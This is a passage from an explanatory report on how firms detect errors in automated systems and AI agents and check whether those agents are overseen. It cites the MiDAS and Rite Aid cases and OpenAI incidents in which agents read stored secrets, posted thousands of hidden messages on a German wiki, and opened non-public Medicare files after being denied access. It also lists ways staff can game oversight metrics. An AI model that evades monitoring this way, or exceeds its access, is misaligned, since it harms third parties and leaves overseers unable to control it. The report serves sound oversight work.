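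The executives' reported reply about the release schedule shows pressure to deliver, which Vaughan also found at NASA. But such pressure alone can lead people to continue a test, even when an anomaly alarms them. To distinguish normalisation from haste, we would need to know why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue on 27 June. If they cited earlier escapes that had done no harm, Vaughan's explanation would fit closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially nothing about its employees' reasoning, so for now Vaughan's explanation is plausible but unproven.

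### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a run

OpenAI announced changes to most stages of this process in August. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Automated alerts page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous, and in the most severe cases they do so at any hour. The company also plans clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

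The most specific change gives the people paged by a severe alert 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has decided that it is dangerous enough to stop. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody had made that decision.

Pausing by default makes sense when a missed warning costs much more than a pause. If a pause costs $50,000 in idle computers and lost working time, and a real breach costs $20 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a one-in-400 chance of being real. A tired engineer on call at night is unlikely to reason this way, particularly if colleagues will complain about the delay, so the rule removes the need to justify the pause.

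A 30-minute limit for acting on the alert could have made a difference on 19 July. Staff began stopping the evaluations more than five and a half hours after the alert. Before then, but more than two hours after the limit would have expired, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

The rule might not have stopped the evaluation in June. The responders confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as a false alarm. But the limit applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI was still working out its severity levels when it published the technical report. If staff had classed the June alert as moderate, the evaluation could have continued even under the new rules. The 30 minutes also begin only when OpenAI pages somebody, which it aims to do within another 30 minutes of detecting the activity.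 OpenAI said it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

Much of the plan was still unfinished in August, and most later evidence is about how much effort the company is making. Altman said in November that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reports that early that month the company announced a second round of intensive security work with an outside firm and more than quadrupled its rewards for people who report critical flaws. More engineers may well find more weaknesses, but these measures do not show whether the people on call now pause a run when they should.

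The same article, which relies on reporting by Reuters, gives a reason for caution about the new escalation rules. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised concerns over several years about who could access OpenAI's code and internal documents, and that these concerns had reached executives and the board. The concerns were about a different problem from the agents, but they had already passed the stage that most of the new rules address. OpenAI could show that the rules work by publishing how long staff took to pause a run after each severe alert and how often they decided to let it continue.

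## How errors go unnoticed when outsiders bear the harm

Many errors never set off an alert because they disrupt nothing inside the firm. By contrast, OpenAI's security tools did flag activity before the Hugging Face breach.

A company discovers many faults without monitoring because they cost it money or stop its work. If the wholesaler's invoice agent failed to pay a supplier, the supplier would soon call and might hold back the next delivery. But when an error hurts only people outside the company, the accounts still balance and the work continues. The company then finds out only if someone complains or appeals, or if a journalist or regulator investigates. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a firm that bears half of a loss may have no financial reason to check for it. It may also never learn that the loss occurred.

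Suppose the wholesaler has an agent that decides 1,000 refund requests a month for damaged goods. It wrongly approves 50 and wrongly refuses 50. The warehouse inspects returned goods and catches 40 of the wrong approvals. Ten of the wrongly refused customers complain, and staff recognise five of these complaints as the agent's mistakes. The company therefore knows about 45 errors, 40 of which favoured the customer, and concludes that the agent is too generous.

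The company tightens the rules. Wrong approvals fall to 20 a month and wrong refusals rise to 120. If the company discovers the same proportion of each as before, it learns of 16 wrong approvals and 12 wrong refusals. Known errors have fallen from 45 to 28, while total errors have risen from 100 to 140. Management believes the agent has improved, and most of the customers it wrongly refused have taken their business elsewhere.

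Complaints, appeals, journalists and regulators each miss some errors, for different reasons. To complain, a person has to know that somebody made a decision about them, suspect that it was wrong and find out whom to tell. Appeals have deadlines, journalists usually need several similar cases before they see a pattern, and regulators can take years.

### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed unemployment benefit dishonestly. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a 2019 federal appeals court decision, summarises how claimants said it worked. The system sent a questionnaire to people whose records did not match. If they did not reply within ten days, or gave certain answers, it found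 them guilty of fraud without any staff looking at the case.

The system created some mismatches itself by spreading earnings evenly over a quarter. Someone who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the seven in which they were entitled to benefits.

Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Some people learned they had been accused only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, so a wrong finding brought the state money and gave it no financial reason to suspect a fault.

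Lawyers for claimants noticed the surge in accusations. In April 2015, a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court, and that August the agency stopped making fraud findings without human review. It later rechecked 22,427 of the automatic findings and reported in December 2016 that 93% of them did not involve fraud. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have owed money because honest mistakes had led the state to overpay them.

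The 93% was also an interim result. In the completed review, 85% of 40,195 fully automatic findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part (Charette, 2018, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*). The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap between the error rates does not measure how much the human reviewers helped, but they clearly let many errors through.

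The federal lawsuit ended in a settlement in early 2017, and by that August the state had refunded about $21 million. In a separate class action, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. That October, nine years after MiDAS began, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### Rite Aid's false matches

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. Software compared the faces of people entering its shops with a database of "persons of interest" and alerted staff when it found a match. In a December 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, alleged that the system ran in hundreds of shops between October 2012 and July 2020 and produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed innocent customers,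 accused them in front of others or called the police, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl.

Rite Aid lost stock when its facial recognition system missed a shoplifter, but little more than an employee's time when the system falsely matched a customer. The FTC alleged that the company did not test the system's accuracy before using it and had no procedure for tracking how often its matches were false. Customers did complain, but the company could not tell from a complaint to one shop how often the same thing happened elsewhere.

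Counting the alerts for each person would have exposed some of the errors without anyone examining the photographs. In one five-day period, the system generated more than 900 alerts for a single person in over 130 shops, from New York to Los Angeles, so most of them had to be wrong.

In July 2020 Reuters showed Rite Aid the findings of an investigation into the cameras, and the company said it had stopped using the software. The FTC brought its case more than three years later. Rite Aid settled but disputed the allegations, calling the system a pilot in a limited number of shops.

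The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. For any other automated system that identified people by their bodies or behaviour, the company had to test its accuracy before use and at least once a year afterwards, tell people when it added them to a database, and investigate their complaints. If it could not control the risks to consumers, it had to switch the system off. Rite Aid went bankrupt and closed its last shops in October 2025, so the order provided little evidence on whether such requirements work.

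Two American settlements in 2025 also involved failures to monitor systems already in use. In January, the SEC announced that the investment firm Two Sigma would pay $90 million. Staff had realised by March 2019 that employees could alter the firm's trading models without approval, but the firm did not begin to fix this until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee's unauthorised changes cost some client funds about $165 million and earned others more than $400 million. Two Sigma repaid the losses. The firm knew about the weakness for over four years, so most of the delay was in acting on it rather than detecting it.

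In July 2025, the student lender Earnest reached a $2.5 million settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had not tested its automated lending models for discrimination. Earnest did not admit the allegations. Rejected applicants could hardly have noticed such discrimination themselves, because each sees only one decision and cannot tell whether the model rejects similar people of another race less often. Only someone with the results for many applicants, usually the lender, can make that comparison.

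### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

An AI agent can also affect people who have no dealings with the company running it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made about 13,000 edits in one week of June 2026 to DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone could edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

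The agents were working on timed research tasks and used the site to leave one another answers. They began posting there on 24 May, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. A moderator noticed the posts and began removing them on 2 June. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* that the agents wrote new posts faster than the site's administrator could delete them. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

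*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the edits as undetected until late August, when outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, came across them while searching the web for unauthorised agents. The wiki's moderator had noticed the posts nearly three months earlier but could not stop the agents at their source. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, although anyone can choose such a name.

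Sources disagree about when OpenAI found out. Reuters broke the story on 4 September in Seetharaman and Satter's *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told them OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into a wider pattern of such activity, but colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

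The researchers' evidence suggests that someone at OpenAI knew earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the posts stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had probably seen the posts and shut the agents down. If so, someone at the company knew by 22 June, although senior officials might have learned of it only in August. But the agents' tasks may instead have ended that day.

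OpenAI acknowledged the posts on 5 September but did not say when it had learned of them. The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited. In its statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to cases of unintended behaviour it had already shared, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. Nolan notes that the European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. That date would show the latest OpenAI could have learned of the posts.

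The number of posts is also uncertain. Seetharaman and Satter give more than 15,000 edits, SiliconANGLE about 17,000 posts and dpa-AFX about 18,000 messages. These figures all cover one website. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, although they often had no independent confirmation and could rarely tell which company was responsible.

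A large organisation is more likely to notice harm and to be heard when it reports it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported on 5 October that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its sites and sent its servers millions of requests (Januschewsky, 2026, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*). The foundation discovered this itself. It has staff who watch its servers, whereas a nearly dormant website may have one volunteer or none.

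### An Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines using a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. After the portal denied it access to some data, the agent opened non-public files there. The files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

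The sources give two dates for the access, apparently because of the time difference. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* puts it on 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts it between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

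OpenAI said it learned of the access in August, in a search of past records begun after the Hugging Face breach. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. The tabled documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, Australian time, so both dates may refer to the same event. On either date, the access had gone undetected for about 54 days.

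OpenAI could stop its own agents once it knew about the problem, but only the Australian government could repair the portal, and the government did not find out for another month. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message at 2:12 p.m. the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the weakness nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

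For Services Australia, the lag was about 84 days. OpenAI took 54 days to learn of the breach and 29 more to send an email about it, which went unread for another day and a half. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the first delay, but the second depended on its willingness to tell the people affected. The government's systems also missed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the investigation would examine why.

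The first public account of the wider damage may have been too favourable. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the agent's contact with three other government sites "entirely normal". One of the sites belonged to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Infobae later reported that OpenAI had notified the state of another case of improper access, and that the state's premier had said an agent entered a research database at the bureau. It is unclear whether this was the contact Marles described.

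OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to notify New South Wales within 48 hours.

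Such notices were still voluntary when the inquiry heard from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says both companies acknowledged this and told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review and promised mandatory reporting, with legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends that officials consider reporting rules but does not itself create a duty.

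### Comparing the detection lags

Each lag in the table ends when the organisation running the system learned of the problem, or at the point by which it must have known.

| Case | Fault began | Operator knew | Detection lag | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | October 2013 | April 2015 at the latest | Up to 18 months | Claimants' lawsuit, April 2015 |
| Rite Aid | October 2012 at the earliest | July 2020 at the latest | Up to 7 years 9 months | Reuters investigation, July 2020 |
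| German wiki | 24 May 2026 | Disputed: by 22 June, or some weeks before 4 September | About 29 days, or up to about 3 months | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September 2026 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 or 12 August 2026 | About 54 days | Australian government, 24 September 2026 |

The two older lags are upper limits, because employees at Michigan's agency or Rite Aid may have recognised the problem much earlier. Those lags also involve systems that made the same kinds of error for years, while OpenAI's agents caused trouble in short episodes.

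A table compiled in 2026 can include an error from June 2026 only if it surfaced within months, so the short lags in recent cases don't show that companies now find such errors faster. The Medicare case also came to light partly by luck, because OpenAI was searching its records after Hugging Face had noticed and announced a different attack.

### What complaints and appeals can show

Companies often treat few complaints as evidence that a system works. If 2% of wrongly refused customers complain, 50 wrong refusals will produce no complaints about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). A fall in complaints can mean that the system makes fewer errors or that customers have given up on the complaints form.

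Appeals are more informative, because somebody examines each case, but the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 applications, 2,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly refused applicants and 1% of the others appeal, there will be 280 appeals. A panel that always decides correctly will reverse 200 of them, or 71%, although only 20% of all the refusals were wrong. If both groups appeal at the same rate, the panel will reverse 20% of the appeals.

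Those 280 results show only that at least 200 of the 10,000 refusals were wrong and at least 80 were right, so the error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 99.2%. A low reversal rate doesn't prove that a system is safe either, because the people with the strongest cases may never have received the notice, as some of Michigan's claimants said happened to them.

A single complaint can still help a firm find many other errors if the firm investigates its cause. Software that mishandles one person's earnings will probably do the same to everyone with a similar work history, so one confirmed error can lead staff to thousands of others. To trace errors this way, a firm would need to record which system made each disputed decision and why a reviewer reversed it.

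As with an agent's unchecked payments, a random sample gives a better estimate of the error rate. If 60 of 300 randomly chosen refusals prove wrong, the true rate is probably between about 15% and 25%. Rereading the file is not always enough. In Michigan, a reviewer who trusted the averaged earnings would have confirmed the accusation, but a call to the claimant or the employer could have shown which weeks the person had worked.

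## Signs that a system is running unchecked

A firm with hundreds of agents cannot recheck a random sample of every agent's decisions each month, so it needs easier ways to choose which agents to check first. Most firms already keep useful records, such as approval logs, staff lists and software bills. But every measure drawn from these records can look bad when nothing is wrong, and staff can learn to make it look good without checking anything.

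### Ownership

| Sign | Data and calculation | Innocent explanation | How staff can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No current owner | Inventory and personnel records: share of agents whose listed owner has left or changed jobs | A colleague took over and nobody updated the list | List a manager who knows nothing about the agent |
| Overdue review | Inventory: days since the review was due | The owner is waiting for a planned update | Change the date without doing the review |
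| Old credentials | Access system: days since anyone last changed the agent's password or key | The agent gets a temporary key for each task, and the record shows only its original registration | Replace the key without asking whether the agent still needs access |
| Spending with no known user | Bills and usage records: cost of agents whose output no team claims | The agent runs only at the end of the year | Charge it to a shared budget |

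The first two measures cover only agents in the inventory. Bills and access records can also reveal unregistered agents, though not all of them. The wholesaler's delivery-date agent came with the company's email software and used a shared account, so neither type of record would probably have revealed it.

### Review

An override is a decision in which the reviewer rejects or changes what the agent proposed.

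| Sign | Data and calculation | Innocent explanation | How staff can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate near 100% | Approval log: approvals divided by all decisions | The agent is accurate | Reject a few harmless requests |
| Few seconds per approval | Approval log: typical time between opening a case and approving it | The reviewer read the file earlier, in another program | Leave the case open while doing something else |
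| No overrides for months | Approval log: time since the last override, compared with the agent's known error rate | Errors are so rare that none was likely | Make trivial changes |
| Approvals in batches | Approval log: share of approvals within a few seconds of the same person's previous one | The reviewer reads all the cases first, then approves them together | Spread out the clicks |

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommended watching approval rates years before AI agents were common. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because a reviewer who approves most outputs unchanged may be working with a good model or may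 not be checking the outputs, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing overrides with the agent's error rate, which can help show whether a reviewer overrides few decisions because the agent is accurate or because she misses its errors. Suppose she overrides two of 2,000 payments. If 1% of the agent's payments are wrong, there were about 20 errors and she caught at most a tenth of them. If 0.1% are wrong, a careful reviewer would override about two. The firm therefore needs to estimate the error rate by checking payments at random.

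Frequent overrides do not prove that oversight is good, since the reviewer may be rejecting correct decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends examining individual cases as well as override rates.

An average review time can hide cases that nobody reads properly. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager who properly reviews candidates a tool has rated "green" but only glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. If he spends three minutes on each of 20 green candidates and four seconds on each of 80 red ones, his average is 39 seconds, which looks acceptable. Calculating the average separately for each rating would reveal the problem.

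Approval logs also omit actions that never needed approval. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off altogether. A firm should therefore track both the approval rate and the share of actions that reach a reviewer.

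Time spent on a review is a weak substitute for evidence of what the reviewer did. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters who spent ten seconds longer on each application made barely more accurate decisions. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which wrong figures were planted in written briefs. Reviewers corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed the error. In all 16 reviews where they missed it, they had never looked at such a line. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they had run generic checks. Recording whether a reviewer opened the relevant contract or invoice may be more useful than recording how long the case was on the screen, although people can open a document without reading it.

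### Monitoring

| Sign | Data and calculation | Innocent explanation | How staff can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacknowledged alerts | Alert system: number and age of alerts that nobody has accepted | They duplicate an alert that someone is already handling | Acknowledge them all without reading them |
| Fall in log volume | Log storage: entries per 100 actions, compared with previous weeks | An update removed duplicate entries | Generate meaningless entries |
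| Nobody opens the dashboard (the screen summarising the agent's activity) | Access records: days since a person last opened it | Staff receive the same figures by email | Open it every morning and look away |
| Outsiders find the faults | Incident records: faults that outsiders reported first, divided by all known faults | Customers notice some faults, such as late refunds, before anyone else can | Record a customer's discovery as the firm's own |

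Dividing the number of log entries by the number of actions keeps a quiet week from looking like a fault. The firm must count the actions from a separate source, such as bank records, because a failure like the one in which OpenAI lost its audit entries could otherwise lower both counts together.

How long alerts wait for a response is often a better sign of trouble than how many there are. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, suggest treating a growing delay between an alert and a person's response as an alarm in itself. They calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 alerts and reviewers kept to the roughly 50 cases a week that people at Anthropic examine, the backlog would take years to clear. They concede that reviewers would probably work faster in an emergency.

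A firm can also lower the share of faults that outsiders report first simply by making it harder to complain.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

A firm can measure whether reviewers catch mistakes by adding known errors to their work and counting how many they find. Airports do this routinely, using a practice called threat image projection. While a security officer examines X-rays of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb. The officer's hit rate is the share of these images the officer detects. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports follow EU rules under which an officer below the minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Officers also see threats more often this way and get feedback they would otherwise almost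 never receive, which may help keep them alert.

The average hit rate at the European airport in the study was 88%, but this probably overstates how well officers detect real weapons. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of the images, and by their ratings 34% of the airport's images looked unrealistic, for instance because a gun passed through the heel of a shoe or lay where no attacker would hide it. If officers caught all the unrealistic images, they caught about 82% of the others, and a real attacker's weapon could be even harder to find.

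Like airports, clinical laboratories in the United States undergo this kind of testing. They must process samples whose results the tester knows but the laboratory does not. Pistillo and colleagues found no published equivalent for the people who review what AI developers' monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers came close, but the participants worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, though not for what.

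Consider the reviewer who handles 600 of an agent's actions a day. Her firm plants one error a day for 20 working days, and she catches six of the 20, or 30%. With so few errors, chance matters a great deal. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.3), n is the number of planted errors (20), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 15% to 52%, so she might catch anywhere from a sixth to half of the errors, but the firm can be fairly sure that she misses a large share.

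The catch rate also helps estimate how many real errors got through. If she corrected nine real errors in the same 20 days, and real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the agent made about 30 and she missed 21. Because the catch rate is itself uncertain, the agent's total could be from 17 to 62.

A firm that plants errors to test a reviewer should also count how often the reviewer rejects correct actions, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Research on baggage screening, such as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, distinguishes four outcomes for this reason. An officer can find a threat, miss one, raise a false alarm or correctly pass a harmless bag.

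At an assumed €60 an hour, the test costs €1,720. Writing 20 realistic errors at an hour each costs €1,200, running the test takes a day (€480), and the reviewer spends 40 minutes on the planted cases (€40). With 100 planted errors and 30 caught, the interval would narrow to between 22% and 40%, but writing the errors alone would cost €6,000. Waiting for real errors can cost far more. If the agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong, somebody would have to recheck about 20,000 actions to find 20 errors, which would cost €40,000.

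Planted errors should be rare enough that reviewers do not start expecting them, and one in 600 is reasonable by that standard. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably still overstate how often reviewers catch errors, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

Approving a planted error must have no effect. At airports, the planted weapon is only an image on the screen. Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw, so approving the dangerous command ran nothing. A firm testing payments can use invented customers and have the payment system block every planted case, whatever the reviewer decides. It should test the block with a harmless case first. Someone other than the reviewer should keep the list of planted cases, confirm each day that none has gone through, and remove them from the accounts and the agent's training data. Reviewers should know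 that the firm runs these tests, but not when.

### The stop drill

In a stop drill, someone authorized to order one asks an agent's owner to halt the agent and times how long that takes, from the request to the agent's last action. That action may come well after the owner presses the stop button.

Timing each step of a drill shows what to fix. Suppose a drill takes 65 minutes. The owner answers after 12 minutes and spends 28 finding a colleague with permission to switch the agent off, and the switch-off takes another five. Refunds already in the queue then keep going out for 20 minutes. Giving the owner permission to switch the agent off would save 28 minutes, and making the switch-off stop queued refunds too would save another 20.

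How quickly a firm must be able to stop an agent depends on what the agent can do. If it can pay out €20,000 an hour and the firm is prepared to lose €5,000, the agent must stop within 15 minutes. An agent may keep running even after a problem is detected. In an incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

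The firm should hold its first drill at a quiet time, with staff ready to do the agent's work by hand and written instructions for restarting it. A single slow result may only mean that the owner was ill that day, but that would still show that nobody could stand in for her. An owner can game the drill by finding out the date and keeping the right colleague nearby, or by halting the part of the agent that people see while its scheduled tasks continue. Choosing the date at random and checking bank or access records for further activity makes both harder. Even an honest drill doesn't test the hardest part, which is deciding whether to stop the agent, because the request makes that decision for the owner. OpenAI's on-call staff had to make it themselves in June.

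### A refund agent with three weak signs

Imagine a furniture retailer whose agent decides refund requests. A supervisor must approve refunds over €100, and 1,200 of them came up between July and September. At the end of September the firm checks three measures that it chose in advance:

- The agent's review is five months overdue. The owner says she is waiting for new refund rules.
- The supervisor has not overridden any of the 1,200 refunds. The agent may have made no mistakes.
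- Customers were the first to report four of the quarter's six known faults. Most of these were late refunds, which customers naturally notice first.

To combine the signs, the firm estimates how likely each reading would be if the agent were neglected and if it were properly overseen. Past inspections suggest that reviews are overdue for 60% of neglected agents and 30% of the others. An earlier check suggests that the agent gets one refund in 1,000 wrong. At 1,200 refunds a quarter, even a supervisor who caught every error would have nothing to override in 30% of quarters (0.999¹²⁰⁰), while one who approves everything would never override. Customers are first to report about 70% of faults in neglected agents and 40% in the others. The table uses these rates to show how likely it is that customers would be first to report exactly four of six faults.

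| Reading | Chance if neglected | Chance if overseen | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Review overdue | 60% | 30% | 2.0 |
| No overrides in 1,200 refunds | 100% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Customers first to report four of six faults | 32% | 14% | 2.3 |

The firm believes that one in ten of its agents is neglected, so the odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by all three ratios raises them to about 15.6 to 9, a probability of 63%. An investigation costs €5,000 and would save about €10,000 if the agent proved to be neglected, so it is worthwhile when that probability is above 50%. No single sign raises the probability beyond 27%, and the strongest two together raise it to only 46%.

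This calculation assumes that the signs are independent. If the owner has been on leave since spring and normally reminds the supervisor to check carefully, her absence could explain both the overdue review and the missing overrides, and counting both would overstate the evidence. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If only one agent in 20 is neglected, an agent with all three signs has a 45% chance of being neglected, and the firm should question the owner or plant a few errors before it pays for an investigation.

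The firm also had to choose its measures in advance, because someone who searched many measures and reported only the worst could make a well-overseen agent look neglected. If such an agent had a 30% chance of a bad reading on each of 12 independent measures, it would show at least three bad readings about 75% of the time.

### Evidence and gaming

Threat image projection has the best evidence of any method described here. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite a finding that officers with higher hit rates also do better in a separate certification test. This supports using the rates to compare officers, but it doesn't show that 88% is a reliable estimate of how many real weapons they would find. It is also weak evidence about planted errors in an agent's payments or code, because catching those takes different skills.

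The other measures rest mostly on practitioners' and researchers' judgement. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend tracking review times, overrides and the detection of planted errors, but did not test whether these identify poor oversight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends several of the same measures, as well as logged stop drills, but reports no new experiment and presents its central claims as hypotheses. The ownership and monitoring signs are plausible because they match how firms have lost track of systems, but they could still produce many false alarms. A firm could test this by recording all the signs for a random selection of agents before inspecting them. After enough inspections, it could replace guesses like those in the refund example with its own figures.

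Staff have more reason to game a measure once their manager sets a target for it. If the furniture retailer required its supervisor to override 2% of refunds, she could meet the target by refusing 24 valid refunds a quarter, and those customers would lose money they were owed. Requiring a written reason for each override would expose some of these refusals, and ICO's *Human review* tells firms to log such reasons. But if only overrides need a reason, agreeing with the system takes less effort than overriding it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would also have reviewers give reasons when they agree, and have someone audit a sample of those agreements.

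Planted errors are harder to game as long as reviewers cannot recognise them. Airport officers told Riz à Porta and colleagues that some projected weapons looked oddly placed. An officer who learns to spot these flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons. A firm that reuses the same 20 fake refunds will have a similar problem once one reviewer describes them to another, so it needs to keep them secret and write new ones regularly.

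## Inventories of AI systems: how they are built and where they fail

A firm can plant test errors or time a stop drill only for a system it knows it has. An inventory should provide that knowledge, and internal auditors also use it to plan their work. An inventory fails when it omits systems, and a complete one is of little use if its entries are wrong or two years out of date.

### What an entry should contain

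The wholesaler's delivery-date agent never had an inventory entry. The table shows what one might have looked like in June, two months after the buyer switched the agent on, and which failure each field helps prevent.

| Field | Example entry | Failure it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The buyer, with the head of purchasing as her deputy | Nobody answers for the agent after the buyer leaves |
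| Purpose | Keep expected delivery dates for 2,000 products until suppliers can confirm them directly | The agent keeps running after a new ordering system replaces it |
| Data and permissions | Reads the suppliers' mailbox and writes to the shared drive. Can also place orders, which it does not need to do | The agent misreads a message and places a large order |
| Model and version | The AI model in the email software, April update | The supplier changes the model and nobody retests the agent |
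| Dependants | Sales quotes and the website's product pages | Somebody switches the agent off and breaks the website |
| Risk class | Medium, because of the access to orders | The agent gets no more checking than a tool that sorts meeting notes |
| Review date | 1 September | The checks lapse and nobody notices |
| Expiry date | 31 October, unless the owner renews | A four-week trial becomes permanent |
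| Stop procedure | How to disable the agent, who may do it, and whom to warn | Staff search for a way to stop the agent while it does damage |

The owner named in an inventory entry has to be an individual. An entry that names "the purchasing department" stays accurate after the buyer leaves, so nobody has a reason to correct it, and nobody in the department has to answer for the agent.

The dependants field is the hardest to fill in. The owner can ask around and look at the shared drive's access records, but she will probably miss some. If she notes when and how she last checked, her successor will know how far to trust the list.

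One number may not be enough to describe an agent's risk class. In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, whose company sells software for governing agents, recommends rating both the risk of what an agent is designed to do and its "blast radius", the damage it could do with the access it has. The delivery-date agent has a low-risk job but a large blast radius. The wholesaler could shrink the blast radius by removing the agent's ability to place orders, without affecting its job.

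Staff also need to know what counts as one system. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, disagreed with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, about how to list one AI tool in the IRS's inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a single entry for the tool. It helped select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units had since begun using it to choose returns for audits based on risk. GAO thought the IRS should list these uses separately because each could have its own risks, but the IRS considered them one use with one goal.

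A workable rule for agents is one entry for each combination of owner, purpose and permissions. The IRS would have split its entry under this rule, while a company running thousands of identical copies of an agent would need only one.

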